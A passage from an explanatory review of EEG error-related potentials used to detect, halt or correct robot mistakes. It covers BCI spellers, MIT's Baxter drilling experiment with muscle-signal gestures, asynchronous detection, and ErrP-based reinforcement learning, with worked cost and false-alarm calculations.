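Spelling systems offer a direct test because researchers have compared them with and without error correction. Dal Seno, Matteucci and Mainardi (2010), in *Online Detection of P300 and Error Potentials in a BCI Speller*, built a speller that cancelled a letter when it detected an ErrP. If it missed an error, the user had to select a backspace and then choose the letter again. Catching an error saved one selection and a false alarm added one. As with the two-choice robot, correction should therefore reduce the number of selections only if the system caught more errors than it raised false alarms.

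Two people used the correction live. For one, the speller got 35 of 109 letters wrong. The decoder caught 23 of these errors but also cancelled 23 correct letters. For the other, the decoder caught 38 of 65 errors but cancelled 46 correct letters. The researchers calculated the overall effect with a measure they had proposed in *The Utility Metric* (2010), which accounts for both the interface and the decoder's accuracy. Although the decoder detected errors well above chance for both people, the correction left the first person's performance practically unchanged (a gain of 1.0011, where 1 means no effect) and reduced the second person's by about 13 percent.

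Schmidt, Blankertz and Treder (2012) had better decoders and mostly better results in *Online detection of error-related potentials boosts the performance of mental typewriters*. Eleven people spelled with and without correction, and the better of two decoders raised their speed by 49 percent on average. The gain was largest when the speller made many mistakes. At 65 percent spelling accuracy, people wrote more than twice as fast with correction as without.

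When the speller was accurate, correction slowed people down. The fastest spelling, about 2.75 characters a minute, came without correction, compared with about 2.5 with either decoder. The better decoder (AUC 0.90) helped only when spelling accuracy was below 95 percent, and the weaker one (AUC 0.79) only when it was below 90 percent. These thresholds are approximate because they come from straight lines fitted to scattered data, but they follow the pattern that the error budget predicts.

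### When a false alarm costs less than an error

So far every wrong action has counted the same, whether the robot or the decoder caused it, which suits Baxter's task. But if the robot instead halts and waits for a person to decide, a false alarm only causes a delay.

Let M be the cost of a wrong action that goes ahead and H the cost of a halt, and suppose that the person always sorts out the problem after a halt. With no override, the average cost per action is pM. With halting, it has three parts:

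cost = p(1 − t)M + ptH + (1 − p)fH

These are the missed errors, the halts for real errors and the halts for false alarms. Halting is worthwhile if the total is less than pM, which gives

pt(M − H) > (1 − p)fH

p > fH / (t(M − H) + fH)

Suppose a wrong action does ten times as much harm as a halt. At the rates in the table, the break-even error rate then drops from 16 percent to about 2 percent. For the robot that errs in 5 percent of its actions, 1,000 actions would do as much harm as 500 halts without the override and about 310 with it. So a decoder that would make this robot perform much worse by reversing its choices could still help by stopping it.

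Even when a halt does little harm, the override can do more harm than good if errors are rare. For the robot that errs in 1 percent of its actions, the same calculation gives a total harm equal to 100 halts without the override and about 168 with it. If a wrong action is only twice as bad as a halt, the break-even error rate is back at 16 percent, as in Dal Seno and colleagues' speller, where an uncaught error takes two selections to fix and a cancelled letter takes one.

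### Moving the threshold

The best threshold follows from the costs. Suppose the probability that a particular action is wrong, given the EEG, is q. Letting it continue costs qM on average, and halting costs H, so the robot should halt when

q > H / M

If a wrong action is as bad as ten halts, a 10 percent probability of error is enough to justify halting. Reversing the robot's choice is worthwhile only when that probability, q, is above one half, because otherwise the original choice is at least as likely to be right as wrong.

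The probability of error must also reflect how often the robot errs in use. Suppose researchers calibrate a decoder on a robot that errs in 30 percent of trials, and the decoder assigns a 60 percent probability of error to a stretch of EEG. If the robot erred in only 5 percent of its actions, the probability for the same EEG would be about 16 percent. A threshold that works with staged errors in the laboratory can therefore be far too lenient for a more reliable robot.

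Salazar-Gomez and colleagues' formula for choosing a threshold gave misses a weight of 0.7 and false alarms 0.3. For the task Baxter actually performed, the error budget gives nearly the opposite emphasis:

errors left = 0.3 × (1 − t) + 0.7 × f

The researchers' formula ranks a threshold with 80 percent detection and 40 percent false alarms above a stricter one with 60 percent detection and 20 percent false alarms. However, the lenient threshold would raise Baxter's error rate from 30 to 34 percent of trials, while the strict one would lower it to 26 percent.

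Part of Baxter's shortfall may therefore have come from the threshold. A decoder so strict that it never reported an error would have matched the robot's own 70 percent. A better threshold probably could not have done much better than that, because the offline AUC was only 0.65. If the decoder's scores for wrong and right moves follow two bell curves of equal width, the best threshold at that AUC would catch about 10 percent of the errors and flag about 3 percent of the correct moves. Baxter's error rate would fall from 30 percent to about 29.4 percent.

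Schmidt and colleagues set their threshold cautiously, aiming for a false alarm rate of at most 5 percent, but the rate came close to 10 percent for two people in live use. They suggested simulating the speller with each person's calibration data to find the setting that gives the fastest spelling.

### Asking for a second signal

More evidence can achieve what a better threshold cannot. Suppose a robot reverses its choice only if two separate signals both indicate an error, each with a detection rate of 70 percent and a false alarm rate of 13.2 percent. If their mistakes are independent, the combined rates are

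t = 0.70 × 0.70 = 49%

f = 0.132 × 0.132 ≈ 1.7%

The break-even point falls to about 3.4 percent. The robot that errs in 5 percent of its actions would now make about 42 errors in 1,000, instead of 50 with no override or 140 with one signal. Two decoders reading the same half-second of EEG would help much less, because a blink or a lapse of attention could cause both to make the same mistake.

A person's reaction to the correction is a more promising source because it comes later and responds to a new event, as in Cruz's speller. Secondary ErrPs might give Baxter a 74 percent success rate, slightly better than the 70 percent it scored alone.

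A robot with three targets would also have to guess which of the other two to switch to. Only half of the detected errors would end at the right target, and the break-even point at the rates in the table would rise from 16 to 27 percent. In *Plug-and-Play Supervisory Control Using Muscle and Brain Signals*, DelPreto, Salazar-Gomez and colleagues avoided the guess by having the robot stop and wait for the person to choose a target with a hand gesture. Trials with a stop and a gesture took about eight seconds longer than trials without intervention, but a false alarm alone no longer sent the arm to the wrong place.

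## Adding muscle signals: the Baxter drilling experiment

In the drilling experiment, when the robot stopped to ask for help, it received the supervisor's answer through muscle signals from the forearm. Electromyography (EMG) records the electrical activity of muscles through electrodes on the skin, and a computer can interpret EMG far more reliably than EEG. DelPreto and colleagues, a team that included all the researchers from the 2017 Baxter study, presented the system at a robotics conference in June 2018. They published a longer paper in the journal *Autonomous Robots* in 2020, with the same seven live sessions and more analysis of the muscle signals. The two papers differ in a few details, one of which affects how to interpret the brain results.

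### One trial with three targets

Baxter held an unplugged power drill in front of a mock aircraft fuselage with three targets, each marked by a light. The supervisor sat behind the robot, wearing an EEG cap and the forearm electrodes. At the start of each trial, one light came on briefly to show the supervisor where the drill should go. Baxter picked a target, with a 70 percent chance of being right, and began to move its arm towards it. As in 2017, the robot was programmed to make mistakes.

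If the decoder detected an ErrP, the arm stopped and the light at Baxter's chosen target came on. The supervisor could then move the light one target to the left by flexing the right wrist, or one to the right by extending it. After 3.5 seconds without another gesture, the arm continued to the lit target.

If the decoder detected nothing, the arm kept going, but the supervisor could stop it at any time with a flick of the wrist. The same gesture moved the light by one target, so it could also correct Baxter's choice. If the arm set off for the wrong target again, the supervisor could interrupt it again.

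Only a gesture could change the target, so after a false alarm from the EEG, the light was still on the right target and the supervisor only had to leave it there.

### Reading the brain

The switch under Baxter's arm again marked the start of each movement, and the decoder used the EEG from 200 to 800 milliseconds afterwards. The researchers asked participants not to gesture during this period, because moving a hand produces brain activity of its own.

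The computer kept oscillations between 1 and 10 cycles per second from nine electrodes over the top of the head. Each electrode provided 154 readings, for a total of 1,386 numbers per trial. Two neural networks, programs built from layers of simple units that add up their inputs using learned weights, processed these numbers. One network had a single layer of 100 units between input and output, and the other had four layers. In offline tests, their AUCs were 0.70 and 0.69. Averaging their outputs improved performance by about 3 percentage points, so the live system used both.

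DelPreto and colleagues chose the threshold with a cost formula like the one from 2017, but gave misses and false alarms equal weight.

### Reading the forearm

The EMG decoder had a harder timing problem because a gesture could come at any moment. Two pairs of electrodes recorded the muscles on the inner and outer sides of the right forearm. The computer smoothed each recording into a curve of muscle activity and kept 80 readings a second. At every new reading, it passed the last 1.2 seconds of both curves (192 numbers) to a neural network with 20 units in its middle layer, which classified them as a left gesture, a right gesture or no gesture.

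The computer accepted a gesture only if at least 60 percent of the latest 12 classifications, which span 150 milliseconds, agreed on it. This kept a single stray classification from stopping the robot.

The network also had to avoid counting one gesture as two. As the hand returns to rest after a left gesture, the opposing muscles become active, which can look like the start of a right gesture. To prevent this, the researchers made extra training examples by shifting recorded gestures in time. They kept the original label for copies shifted by up to 0.1 seconds and labeled those shifted by 0.4 to 0.5 seconds "no gesture". The network learned to respond only when a gesture was near the middle of the 1.2-second window.

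This made the decoder steadier but slower. On average, it detected left gestures 1.15 seconds after the hand began to move and right gestures after 1.09 seconds. Most of that delay follows from the design. A gesture lasted about 0.8 seconds, so its midpoint came 0.4 seconds after it began. That midpoint took another 0.6 seconds to reach the middle of the window, and enough classifications agreed about 0.1 seconds later.

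### Decoders trained only on other people

In the 2017 study, Salazar-Gomez and colleagues trained a new decoder for each person, starting with 50 calibration trials. In the drilling experiment, neither decoder was trained on data from the person using it, an approach the researchers call "plug-and-play".

To provide muscle signals, each participant first made 50 gestures on cue in a five-minute block. The recordings were used to train later participants' decoders, but never the participant's own. Three other people had supplied data beforehand, so the first participant's decoder was trained on data from three people and the seventh's on data from nine.

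This can work because people bend their wrists in similar ways. The strength of an EMG signal depends on the person and the electrode placement, so the computer rescaled every window to run from 0 to 1. That removed most differences in strength but kept the pattern of which muscle was active and when. Rescaling each window separately also helped compensate for changes during the session, such as muscle fatigue.

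In the 2020 article, DelPreto and colleagues tested how many people's data such a decoder needs. They analyzed the cued gestures offline, training networks on every possible group drawn from the ten people and testing each network on the people left out. Networks trained on nine people classified the tenth person's gestures correctly in 91.2 percent of trials on average. When an algorithm picked about four people whose gestures covered the main patterns, the average was 94.4 percent. A few well-chosen people may therefore be enough, although ten is a small group to choose from.

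The brain decoder had much less training data. It came from three people according to the conference paper, but from three sessions with two people according to the 2020 article. The researchers trained the decoder once and used it unchanged for all seven participants, relying on the ErrP having a similar shape in everyone. Three sessions of the usual length would contain about 480 trials, while the first layer of the simpler network alone has almost 139,000 weights. With so few examples, the networks could easily have learned quirks of those two or three people.

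The conference paper gives another reason for leaving the decoder unchanged, which is that its classification errors would let the gestures take over. The experiment mainly tested the combined system, and the team could have built a better EEG part.

### What the seven participants achieved

The seven participants needed no experience with EEG or EMG, and the researchers did not screen them for strong signals. Each session lasted about two hours. All the results below come from live use, though in the cued block participants got no feedback and the robot did not move.

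| Measure | Result | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Baxter's first choice was right | 69.5% | 7 people, 1,054 trials |
| Final target was right | 97.3% | 7 people, 1,054 trials |
| EEG decoder was right | about 54% | 7 people |
| Cued gestures read correctly, once each | 92.8% | 7 people, 345 gestures |
| Free left gestures read correctly | 65.8% | 6 people, 336 gestures |
| Free right gestures read correctly | 85.2% | 6 people, 237 gestures |
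| Gestures detected when there was none | 17 | 6 people, about 5 hours |

The number of trials comes from DelPreto and colleagues' conference poster, which lists a count for each person. The counts average 151, which matches the 2020 article but not the conference paper, which gives 156. The counts exclude trials in which participants said they had been distracted. The figures for free gestures cover only six people because the researchers checked them against video and did not film the first session.

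The 54 percent figure for the EEG decoder appears in the 2020 article and in the 2026 review by Achanccaray and colleagues. According to the review, the researchers tested the EEG decoder on only two people and the EMG decoder on only three. But those are the numbers of people who supplied the initial training data, and the live tests had seven participants.

Baxter's first choice was wrong in about 320 of the 1,054 trials, but the drill ended at the wrong target in only about 28, usually because the system had not detected a gesture.

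The gestures succeeded even though the decoder read only 73.8 percent of the free ones correctly. Most of its errors were missed gestures, typically when someone made several in quick succession. It misread only six, all left gestures that it took for right ones. Performance varied between people, and one participant accounted for 23 of the 35 missed right gestures. A missed gesture did little harm because the supervisor could see that the light had not moved and try again. If each attempt has a 74 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, at least one of three will succeed about 98 percent of the time.

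### How little the brain signal added

An accuracy of 54 percent is low for this task, since a decoder that never reported an error would have scored 69.5 percent. The conference paper shows the detection and false alarm rates only in a chart, but describes performance as "relatively balanced" between trials with and without errors. If so, the decoder flagged as errors roughly 54 percent of the wrong choices and 46 percent of the right ones.

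At those rates, 1,000 trials would produce about 165 alarms for real errors and 320 false alarms, so only 34 percent of the alarms would be correct. Since 30.5 percent of all Baxter's choices were wrong, a choice that set off an alarm was only slightly more likely than average to be a mistake.

The decoder's small training set was probably not the only cause. In the 2020 article, the researchers also compared averaged signals from the two experiments. The expected peaks were visible in recordings from the 2017 study but much less so in the live drilling sessions, which would limit even a better decoder. The researchers suggest electrical interference as a possible cause, because participants sat close to the robot and its motors.

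The gestures therefore produced nearly all of Baxter's corrections. An ErrP could stop the arm, but without a gesture the arm would have continued to the same target. If the supervisors had never gestured, the drill would have reached the right target in about 69.5 percent of trials, no matter how good the EEG decoder was. With gestures and no EEG, they could still have interrupted every mistake they noticed. The researchers did not test gestures alone, but the final accuracy would probably have been close to 97 percent.

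The EEG could still have helped by stopping the robot sooner. A detected ErrP stopped the arm a little over 0.8 seconds after it began to move. A supervisor who waited for the EEG window to close and then gestured immediately would have stopped it after about 1.9 seconds. When the decoder caught an error, the robot therefore stopped at least a second sooner than it would have with a gesture.

However, the trials as a whole did not get shorter. An EEG stop followed by gestures added 8.2 seconds to a trial, compared with 5.6 seconds for an interruption by gesture alone. Neither paper explains the difference. Perhaps supervisors needed a moment to respond to the unexpected stop, while those who interrupted Baxter themselves had already decided what to do.

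By a rough estimate, adding EEG to the gestures nearly doubled the delay and hardly changed where the drill ended up. This assumes that each false alarm held up the robot for 3.5 seconds, the time it waited for a gesture. At the estimated rates, interventions and false alarms would add about 54 minutes to 1,000 trials. If supervisors had used gestures alone, at 5.6 seconds for each wrong choice, the delay would have been about 28 minutes.

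The publicity gave the brain signal a larger role. MIT News' *How to control robots with brainwaves and hand gestures* correctly reported that Baxter's success rate rose from 70 percent to more than 97 percent "with human supervision", but did not give the EEG decoder's accuracy. It also said that organisations could use the system in real-world settings without training it on their workers. The results support this for the gestures but not for the EEG. The lab's project page, MIT CSAIL's *Supervising Robots with Muscle and Brain Signals*, says that a person can stop the robot immediately "by just mentally evaluating its choices". In the experiment, the brain signal stopped Baxter for only about half of its mistakes, and almost as often when it had made none.

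### Pairing a fast alarm with a deliberate correction

The design worked, because it kept a very poor alarm from sending the drill to the wrong target. If Baxter had switched to one of the other two targets at random after every alarm, with no gestures to correct it, about 540 of 1,000 trials would have ended at the wrong target, compared with 305 if it had acted by itself.

With gestures as the only way to change the target, the error budget becomes very simple:

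errors left ≈ p × u

As before, p is the robot's own error rate, and u is the share of its mistakes that the supervisor's gestures fail to fix. In the experiment, p was 30.5 percent and u was about 9 percent, so the error rate after correction was their product, about 2.7 percent. The EEG decoder's detection rate and false alarm rate affect how soon the robot stops and how often it stops unnecessarily, but they are not part of the formula.

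At the estimated rates, adding the alarm is therefore worthwhile only if the benefit of catching a real error early is about twice the harm of a needless halt. That could be true of a live drill about to damage an aircraft, but not of an unplugged one in a laboratory. For a robot that errs in only 5 percent of its actions, the benefit would have to be about 16 times the harm.

The backup also requires the supervisor to keep watching and have a hand free. MIT News reports that the team imagined the system helping elderly people and workers with limited mobility. Someone who can still move a wrist could benefit, but people with locked-in syndrome, whom the earlier Baxter work was meant to help, could not make the gestures and would have only the EEG, the weaker part of the system.

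## Stopping a moving robot when the moment of error is unknown

The switch under Baxter's arm gave the decoder a known moment to examine, but a robot that moves continuously can make an error at any time. For such robots, Omedes, Iturrate and Montesano (2014) proposed a sliding window in *Asynchronous detection of error potentials*. The decoder tests the latest stretch of EEG, moves the window forward slightly and tests again. Researchers call this asynchronous detection.

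### How small false alarm rates add up

Each test is another chance to raise a false alarm. Suppose a decoder makes n tests during a correct movement, and each has an independent probability a of a false alarm. Then

P(at least one false alarm) = 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

The robot-arm test by Lopes-Dias and colleagues, which supplied the rates for the error budget, gives realistic values. Their decoder tested the EEG every 18 milliseconds, and a correct movement lasted about 2.02 seconds, so n was about 112. Even if only 1 percent of tests gave a false alarm, the chance of at least one during the movement would be

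1 − 0.99¹¹² ≈ 68%

To match the 13.2 percent that the researchers measured, a would have to be about 0.13 percent, or one test in 800.

This calculation overstates the risk of a false alarm because it treats the tests as independent. Each window was 450 milliseconds long and shared 96 percent of its data with the next, so false alarms tend to come in runs. Only about four and a half windows fit into a movement without overlapping. With that many independent tests, a 1 percent rate would cause a false alarm in about 4 percent of movements. The real figure for a given rate a lies between these two estimates.

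Overlap does not solve the problem of longer movements, however. If the risk stays the same from one moment to the next, a rate of 13.2 percent per 2.02 seconds grows as follows:

| Length of correct movement | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 13% |
| 5 seconds | 30% |
| 10 seconds | 50% |
| 30 seconds | 88% |
| 1 minute | 99% |

On average, a false alarm would come about every 14 seconds. If the robot made one mistake a minute, there would be about four false alarms for each mistake, and an override that treated every alarm as an error would do more harm than good.

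### A robot arm that froze without warning

Lopes-Dias and colleagues, at Graz University of Technology in Austria, asked 15 volunteers to steer a robot arm to one of two targets by sliding their right hand across a table. A sensor tracked the hand, which a box hid from view, and the robot's hand moved three times as far as the volunteer's. In 9 of every 30 trials, the robot stopped following the volunteer's hand, rose 5 centimetres and stayed there. This happened at a random point between about a quarter and two-thirds of the way to the target.

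During the first 240 trials, if the arm froze, it stayed still until the six-second trial ended. The researchers used the recordings from these trials to fit a decoder to each person. In the last 120 trials, the decoder ran live. If it detected an ErrP after a freeze, the robot's hand came back down and the volunteer regained control, with six extra seconds to reach the target.

The brain signal therefore restarted a robot arm that had already stopped, rather than stopping a moving one. The researchers counted false alarms but did not let them affect the arm, so the brain signal controlled it only after real errors.

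The decoder used 61 electrodes. Each window contained 225 readings per electrode, or 13,725 numbers in total. Principal component analysis condensed these to about 140 numbers, which linear discriminant analysis turned into a probability of error. The decoder raised an alarm when this probability exceeded a threshold in two consecutive windows. For each person, the researchers chose from 41 candidate thresholds the one that gave the largest product of the detection rate and the share of correct trials without an alarm.

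Because there was no fixed moment to check, the study scored whole trials. A correct trial counted as a success only if the decoder never raised an alarm. This happened in 86.8 percent of correct trials, a figure called the true negative rate. An error trial counted as a success only if the decoder raised no alarm before the freeze and at least one after it, which happened in 70 percent of error trials.

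The second rule strictly penalizes early alarms but allows late ones. In the live trials, any alarm after the freeze counted as a detection, and there were more than four seconds in which one could occur. At the false alarm rate in correct trials, roughly a quarter of such periods would contain an alarm by chance. But chance cannot explain most of the detections, because every participant had a large cluster of alarms within one second of the freeze.

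Stopping the hand may also have helped the decoder. During calibration, volunteers had to keep still after a freeze but kept moving in correct trials, so some of the difference in EEG between the two could reflect the end of a hand movement rather than the recognition of an error.

Even a correct detection takes time. The researchers trained the decoder on EEG from 300 to 750 milliseconds after the freeze, so it usually needed about three-quarters of a second to detect an error. The robot took another 0.21 seconds to begin a movement after a command. In a typical correct trial, the arm travelled at least 23 centimetres in two seconds. At that speed, it would travel about 11 centimetres after a mistake before it began to stop.

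### The same task with people who have spinal cord injuries

A year later, the group tested whether a new user could skip calibration. In *Online asynchronous detection of error-related potentials in participants with a spinal cord injury*, Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and colleagues (2020) trained a single "generic" decoder on data from the 15 earlier volunteers and used it with 16 new people. Eight had spinal cord injuries in the neck or upper back, and the other eight were able-bodied people of similar age and the same sex.

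The decoder never changed. Everyone began with the same threshold, and the researchers adjusted it for each person after each of the first three blocks of 30 trials. They calculated the results from the remaining five blocks. This time an alarm had to come within 1.5 seconds of the freeze to count, so the detection rates are not directly comparable with the earlier 70 percent.

| Live result, generic decoder | Spinal cord injury | Able-bodied |
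|---|---|---|
| Errors detected, with no earlier false alarm | 46.9% | 56.4% |
| Errors detected, ignoring earlier false alarms | 67.2% | 71.1% |
| Correct trials with no alarm | 71.9% | 77.9% |
| One-second intervals with a false alarm, in correct trials | 18% | 15% |

The last row is the average of the individual rates. The first two rows show how much false alarms matter in asynchronous detection. In the group with spinal cord injuries, the decoder responded to about two-thirds of the errors, but in 20 percent of error trials it raised a false alarm before the error happened. A robot that stopped at every alarm would have stopped in those trials while it was still working properly.

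False alarms varied widely between people. In correct trials, they occurred in 2.3 percent of one-second intervals for the best able-bodied participant and 36.6 percent for one person with a spinal cord injury. Even at the best rate, an hour of movement would contain about 80 one-second intervals with a false alarm. This is partly because the researchers chose thresholds that balanced hits and false alarms over trials lasting about two seconds. A robot in use all day would need a much stricter threshold and would miss more errors.

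The generic decoder did better than chance for 11 of the 16 people, including four of the eight with spinal cord injuries. The other four with injuries had no clear ErrP. Lopes-Dias and colleagues doubt that the injury itself was the cause, because the first four had responses like those of the able-bodied participants. In an offline analysis, personal decoders also did no better than chance for three of the five people for whom the generic decoder had failed, so more calibration would probably not have helped those three.

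All the participants could still move an arm, which they needed to steer the robot. The Graz group later removed that requirement with a closed-loop system, described in *Towards unlocking motor control in spinal cord injured*, that combined error detection with decoding of attempted arm movements. Twelve able-bodied people and one person with a spinal cord injury tried it.

Neither freezing-arm experiment tested how people would react to a robot that kept stopping for no reason. In 2019, Lopes-Dias and colleagues expected that showing people the false alarms would do no harm and might improve performance. By 2020, they instead expected that frequent false alarms would make people lose interest or start to ignore the feedback, which might change their ErrPs. If so, a decoder with a high false alarm rate could gradually weaken the signal it depends on.

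### Errors with no clear beginning

Many robot mistakes are harder to notice than a sudden freeze because they become apparent gradually, as when an arm drifts towards the wrong object. *Feel Your Reach*, an overview of the Graz group's work, describes an earlier offline study in which the group examined a milder version of this problem. Fifteen people steered a cursor with a joystick and sometimes lost control of it. In one condition, random jitter made the loss of control harder to see, and the brain's response came later and had lower peaks.

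Kim, Maurus and colleagues (2022) studied a slower error in *Continuous ErrP detections during multimodal human-robot interaction*. Nine people watched a simulated humanoid robot at a workbench on the Moon. The robot announced which tool it would choose (a spanner, a screwdriver or a hammer), moved its arm for about five seconds and then pointed at one. In a third of the episodes, it pointed at a different tool from the one it had announced.

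A viewer might suspect the mistake as soon as the arm changes direction, or be sure only once the finger points. The researchers therefore trained the decoder on several windows, some measured forwards from the start of the movement and others backwards from the start of the pointing gesture. The decoder then tested a 900-millisecond window every 50 milliseconds. Some participants reported that the robot's jerky movements made its direction harder to judge.

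Balanced accuracy, the mean of the detection rate and the true negative rate, averaged 91 percent, with individual results between 80 and 97 percent. Unlike the Graz researchers, Kim and colleagues scored only windows that ended within a two-second period when the arm's position made its choice clear, so the decoder did not have to avoid false alarms throughout the movement.

If the decoder were equally accurate for errors and correct actions, 9 percent of the windows from correct episodes would give a false alarm. Between five and six separate windows fit into the five-second movement. If false alarms occurred independently across windows, about 40 percent of correct movements would contain at least one. The decoder classified the EEG while people watched, but its output had no effect on the robot.

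### Errors that people feel

People in physical contact with a robot can notice its mistakes without looking. In *Detection of tactile-based error-related potentials (ErrPs) in human-robot interaction*, Kim and Kirchner (2023) had eight people wear an orthosis, a motorised brace, on the right arm and repeatedly bend and straighten the arm. In 6 of every 32 movements, the brace pushed the other way for a quarter of a second, and the wearers pressed a button with their left hand when they felt it.

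The decoder detected 95.9 percent of these errors with a false alarm rate of 0.8 percent, which gives a balanced accuracy of 97.5 percent. These are among the best results for any ErrP decoder, but they come from offline analysis. The computer cut out a window of EEG around each error and around a marked moment in each correct movement, so the decoder did not have to search for errors in the continuous signal. If the decoder had the same false alarm rate for each second of continuous use, it would raise a false alarm about every two minutes.

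It is also unclear how much of the success came from error recognition. People pressed the button after 0.75 seconds on average, and the window lasted until one second after the error, so it often included brain activity related to the press. Correct movements required no press. *Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency* (2026) has the same weakness, and the researchers acknowledge they cannot fully rule out a contribution from the movement.

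Kim and Kirchner checked this in two people. One repeated the full experiment on another day without pressing a button, and balanced accuracy was again about 99 percent. For the other, they applied the decoder from the main experiment to new recordings with at most 18 errors in each condition. Without a button press, the decoder detected every error, but its false alarm rate rose to 17 percent. When the person deliberately waited several seconds before pressing, it detected only 53 percent of errors.

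The first check suggests that a decoder can work without the button press, though only one person took part. It does not show whether the decoder detected the error or the physical push, because the brace pushed against the arm only in error trials. Feeling the push could evoke a brain response whether or not the wearer judged it to be a mistake. An equally strong push that helped the movement would be a useful control.

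A robot worn on the body can also evoke error signals by misreading the wearer's intention. In *Characterizing Expectation Mismatch in a Brain-Controlled Upper-Body Rehabilitation Exoskeleton*, people controlled an exoskeleton by imagining reaching or resting. A decoder that had to work across people distinguished the exoskeleton's unintended actions from correct ones with an average AUC of 0.77, well above chance but far below the near-perfect results with the orthosis.

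### An emergency stop for an assembly robot

Factory workers who share a task with a robot may have both hands full when something goes wrong. In *Feasibility of detecting potential emergencies in symbiotic human-robot collaboration*, Buerkle, Bamber and colleagues (2021) examined whether EEG could provide a hands-free emergency stop. Twenty-one people worked with a robot arm on ten assembly tasks. The researchers staged three kinds of emergency, in which the robot dropped a workpiece, crushed it against the table or moved unexpectedly.

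The participants wore a mobile EEG headset with 14 electrodes. The computer compared the EEG with short wave shapes of different widths and counted the peaks in the result. A decision tree, which classifies data through a series of simple tests, then used the counts to identify emergencies. Buerkle and colleagues report high accuracy and similar brain responses to all three emergencies, which would let one decoder handle events it was not trained on.

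Achanccaray and colleagues classify the work as offline ErrP detection, meaning that no brain signal stopped the robot during the experiment. They also note that the participants had no experience working with robots, which could affect how their brains responded to an emergency. An experienced operator might be less startled by a dropped part or recognise a dangerous movement sooner.

According to the review, the best window was 250 milliseconds long. A short window takes less time to record, but it does not make the brain react sooner. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) points out that an ErrP occurs only after the error, which may delay the correction. An object dropped from one metre reaches the floor in about 0.45 seconds, before most ErrP decoders would have enough data to react. Stopping the robot could prevent further damage after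 a drop, and might limit the damage if the robot was slowly crushing something. Buerkle and colleagues intended the EEG to supplement existing safety systems.

### Slowing down or handing back control

Hemanth Manjunatha's group at Oklahoma State University is developing a system that could stop a robot, slow it down or return control to a human operator. *OSU research uses brain signals to improve robot decision-making* (2026), the university's announcement, describes the system as meant for remotely controlled robots in places such as nuclear sites and the deep sea. A brief slowdown disrupts a robot's task less than a full stop, so this graded response could make frequent false alarms easier to tolerate.

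The plan combines the ErrP decoder with Signal Temporal Logic, a mathematical language for rules about how measurements may change over time. One rule might require a robot to stay at least half a metre from a person, and another might require it to slow to a certain speed within a second of an alarm. The distance rule would apply even if the decoder missed an ErrP. Both rules still depend on accurate inputs, so a false alarm from the decoder would slow the robot under the second rule.

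The group plans to shorten calibration by training a general model of brain signals and then adjusting it to each user. The group uses NVIDIA software to simulate many robot interactions and to connect the system to physical robots. Oklahoma State University describes these methods in detail but gives no detection rate, false alarm rate or number of participants.

The announcement also says that the robot can respond "in milliseconds" and that the brain reacts to an error faster than a person can move a hand. The brain's response does begin before the hand moves, but the Graz decoder needed about three-quarters of a second of EEG to recognise it, roughly as long as the orthosis wearers took to press their button.

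The publication list of Manjunatha's iHuman Lab, which runs to 2025, contains no paper on ErrPs. The closest studies used EEG to estimate how difficult a task was, or how well it was going, when a person and a robot moved an object together. In December 2025, the lab announced a grant of computing hardware from NVIDIA and a grant from Neurable for brain-computer interface research, so the project appears to be at an early stage. The university says the group will release all its data, models and code, which would let other researchers measure how often the system stops a robot without cause.

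## Teaching a robot which gesture means which action

An override corrects only the current action, whereas an ErrP used as a reward changes how the robot chooses later actions. In *Learning from EEG Error-related Potentials in Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2010), Chavarriaga and Millán describe the person as a critic who judges the device's actions instead of giving it commands.

### Reaching a place that someone has in mind

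In Iturrate and colleagues' 2010 test with two people, the simulated robot chose among five positions and received graded rewards: −1 for a large error, −0.5 for a small one and +1 for no error. *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* (Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis, 2022) reports that the decoder correctly distinguished large errors from small ones only about 70 percent of the time for one person and 60 percent for the other. In another study by Iturrate's group, with a real robot arm, the decoder could not distinguish them at all. Most later experiments used only two reward values, one for an ErrP and one for its absence.

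The group's larger experiment was meant to help develop prosthetic limbs that learn movements from their owners' reactions. In *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control*, Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues (2015) had twelve people watch a cursor move along a line of nine positions, and a simulated robot arm and a real one each move among 13 positions. Calibration took 25 minutes on average. The participants then watched runs of 100 actions. They knew the target position, but the program was not given it. Whenever the device reached the target, it started again from a random position.

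The program used Q-learning, which stores a value for every action at every position. All values began at zero, so the device moved at random. After each action, the program updated one value:

new value = old value + 0.1 × (reward + 0.4 × best value at the next position − old value)

The reward was −1 if the decoder detected an ErrP and +1 if it did not. The decoder was right about 73 percent of the time, so more than a quarter of the rewards were wrong. If it was equally accurate for wrong and correct actions, wrong ones earned −0.46 on average and correct ones +0.46, so their values still gradually separated.

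The devices reached about 12 targets per run, compared with 2.3 for random movement. By the end, the cursor needed 1.19 times the minimum number of moves. This was close to the best it could do, because the program still picked a random action about a fifth of the time to keep exploring. If half of those random moves went the wrong way, even a perfectly trained cursor would need about 1.25 times the minimum. The arms, which had more positions and directions to learn, needed about twice the minimum.

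Two further results suggest that the decoder was responding to errors. The arms learned to reach targets on the left and right about as well as those above and below, though calibration had used only the targets above and below. The researchers also checked whether the decoder was picking up eye movements, and found that it could not distinguish one direction of movement from another. The decoder's accuracy stayed about the same throughout a run, while the device went from moving at random to making few mistakes, which is some evidence that errors do not have to be rare for a decoder to detect them.

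A program that starts with a list of possible goals can learn faster by inferring which one the person has in mind. In a study that Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues describe, Iturrate's group computed the best route to each of 25 squares in advance. During live use, the program updated the probability of each goal after every move. For example, an ErrP after a move to the left made goals on the left less likely. The cursor reached the goal within 21 to 25 steps, compared with about 150 for random movement, but only four people took part.

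### A robot that does not know the gestures

Kim, Kirchner and colleagues, at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence in Bremen, wanted a robot to respond differently depending on what a person asked for, rather than just learn to reach one target. In *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, people used three hand gestures to send a robot arm left, right or forward. They knew what each gesture meant, but nobody programmed those meanings into the robot.

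A small sensor with infrared cameras recorded each gesture as four numbers, three for the direction the palm was facing and one for how tightly the hand was closed. The program received these numbers without a label such as "left" and chose one of the three movements. It judged each choice from the person's EEG, its only source of reward.

To calibrate the decoder, each person watched 360 movements, 40 of them wrong, without making any gestures. This was quicker than recording examples during real interaction. The researchers then used the same decoder while the person controlled the robot.

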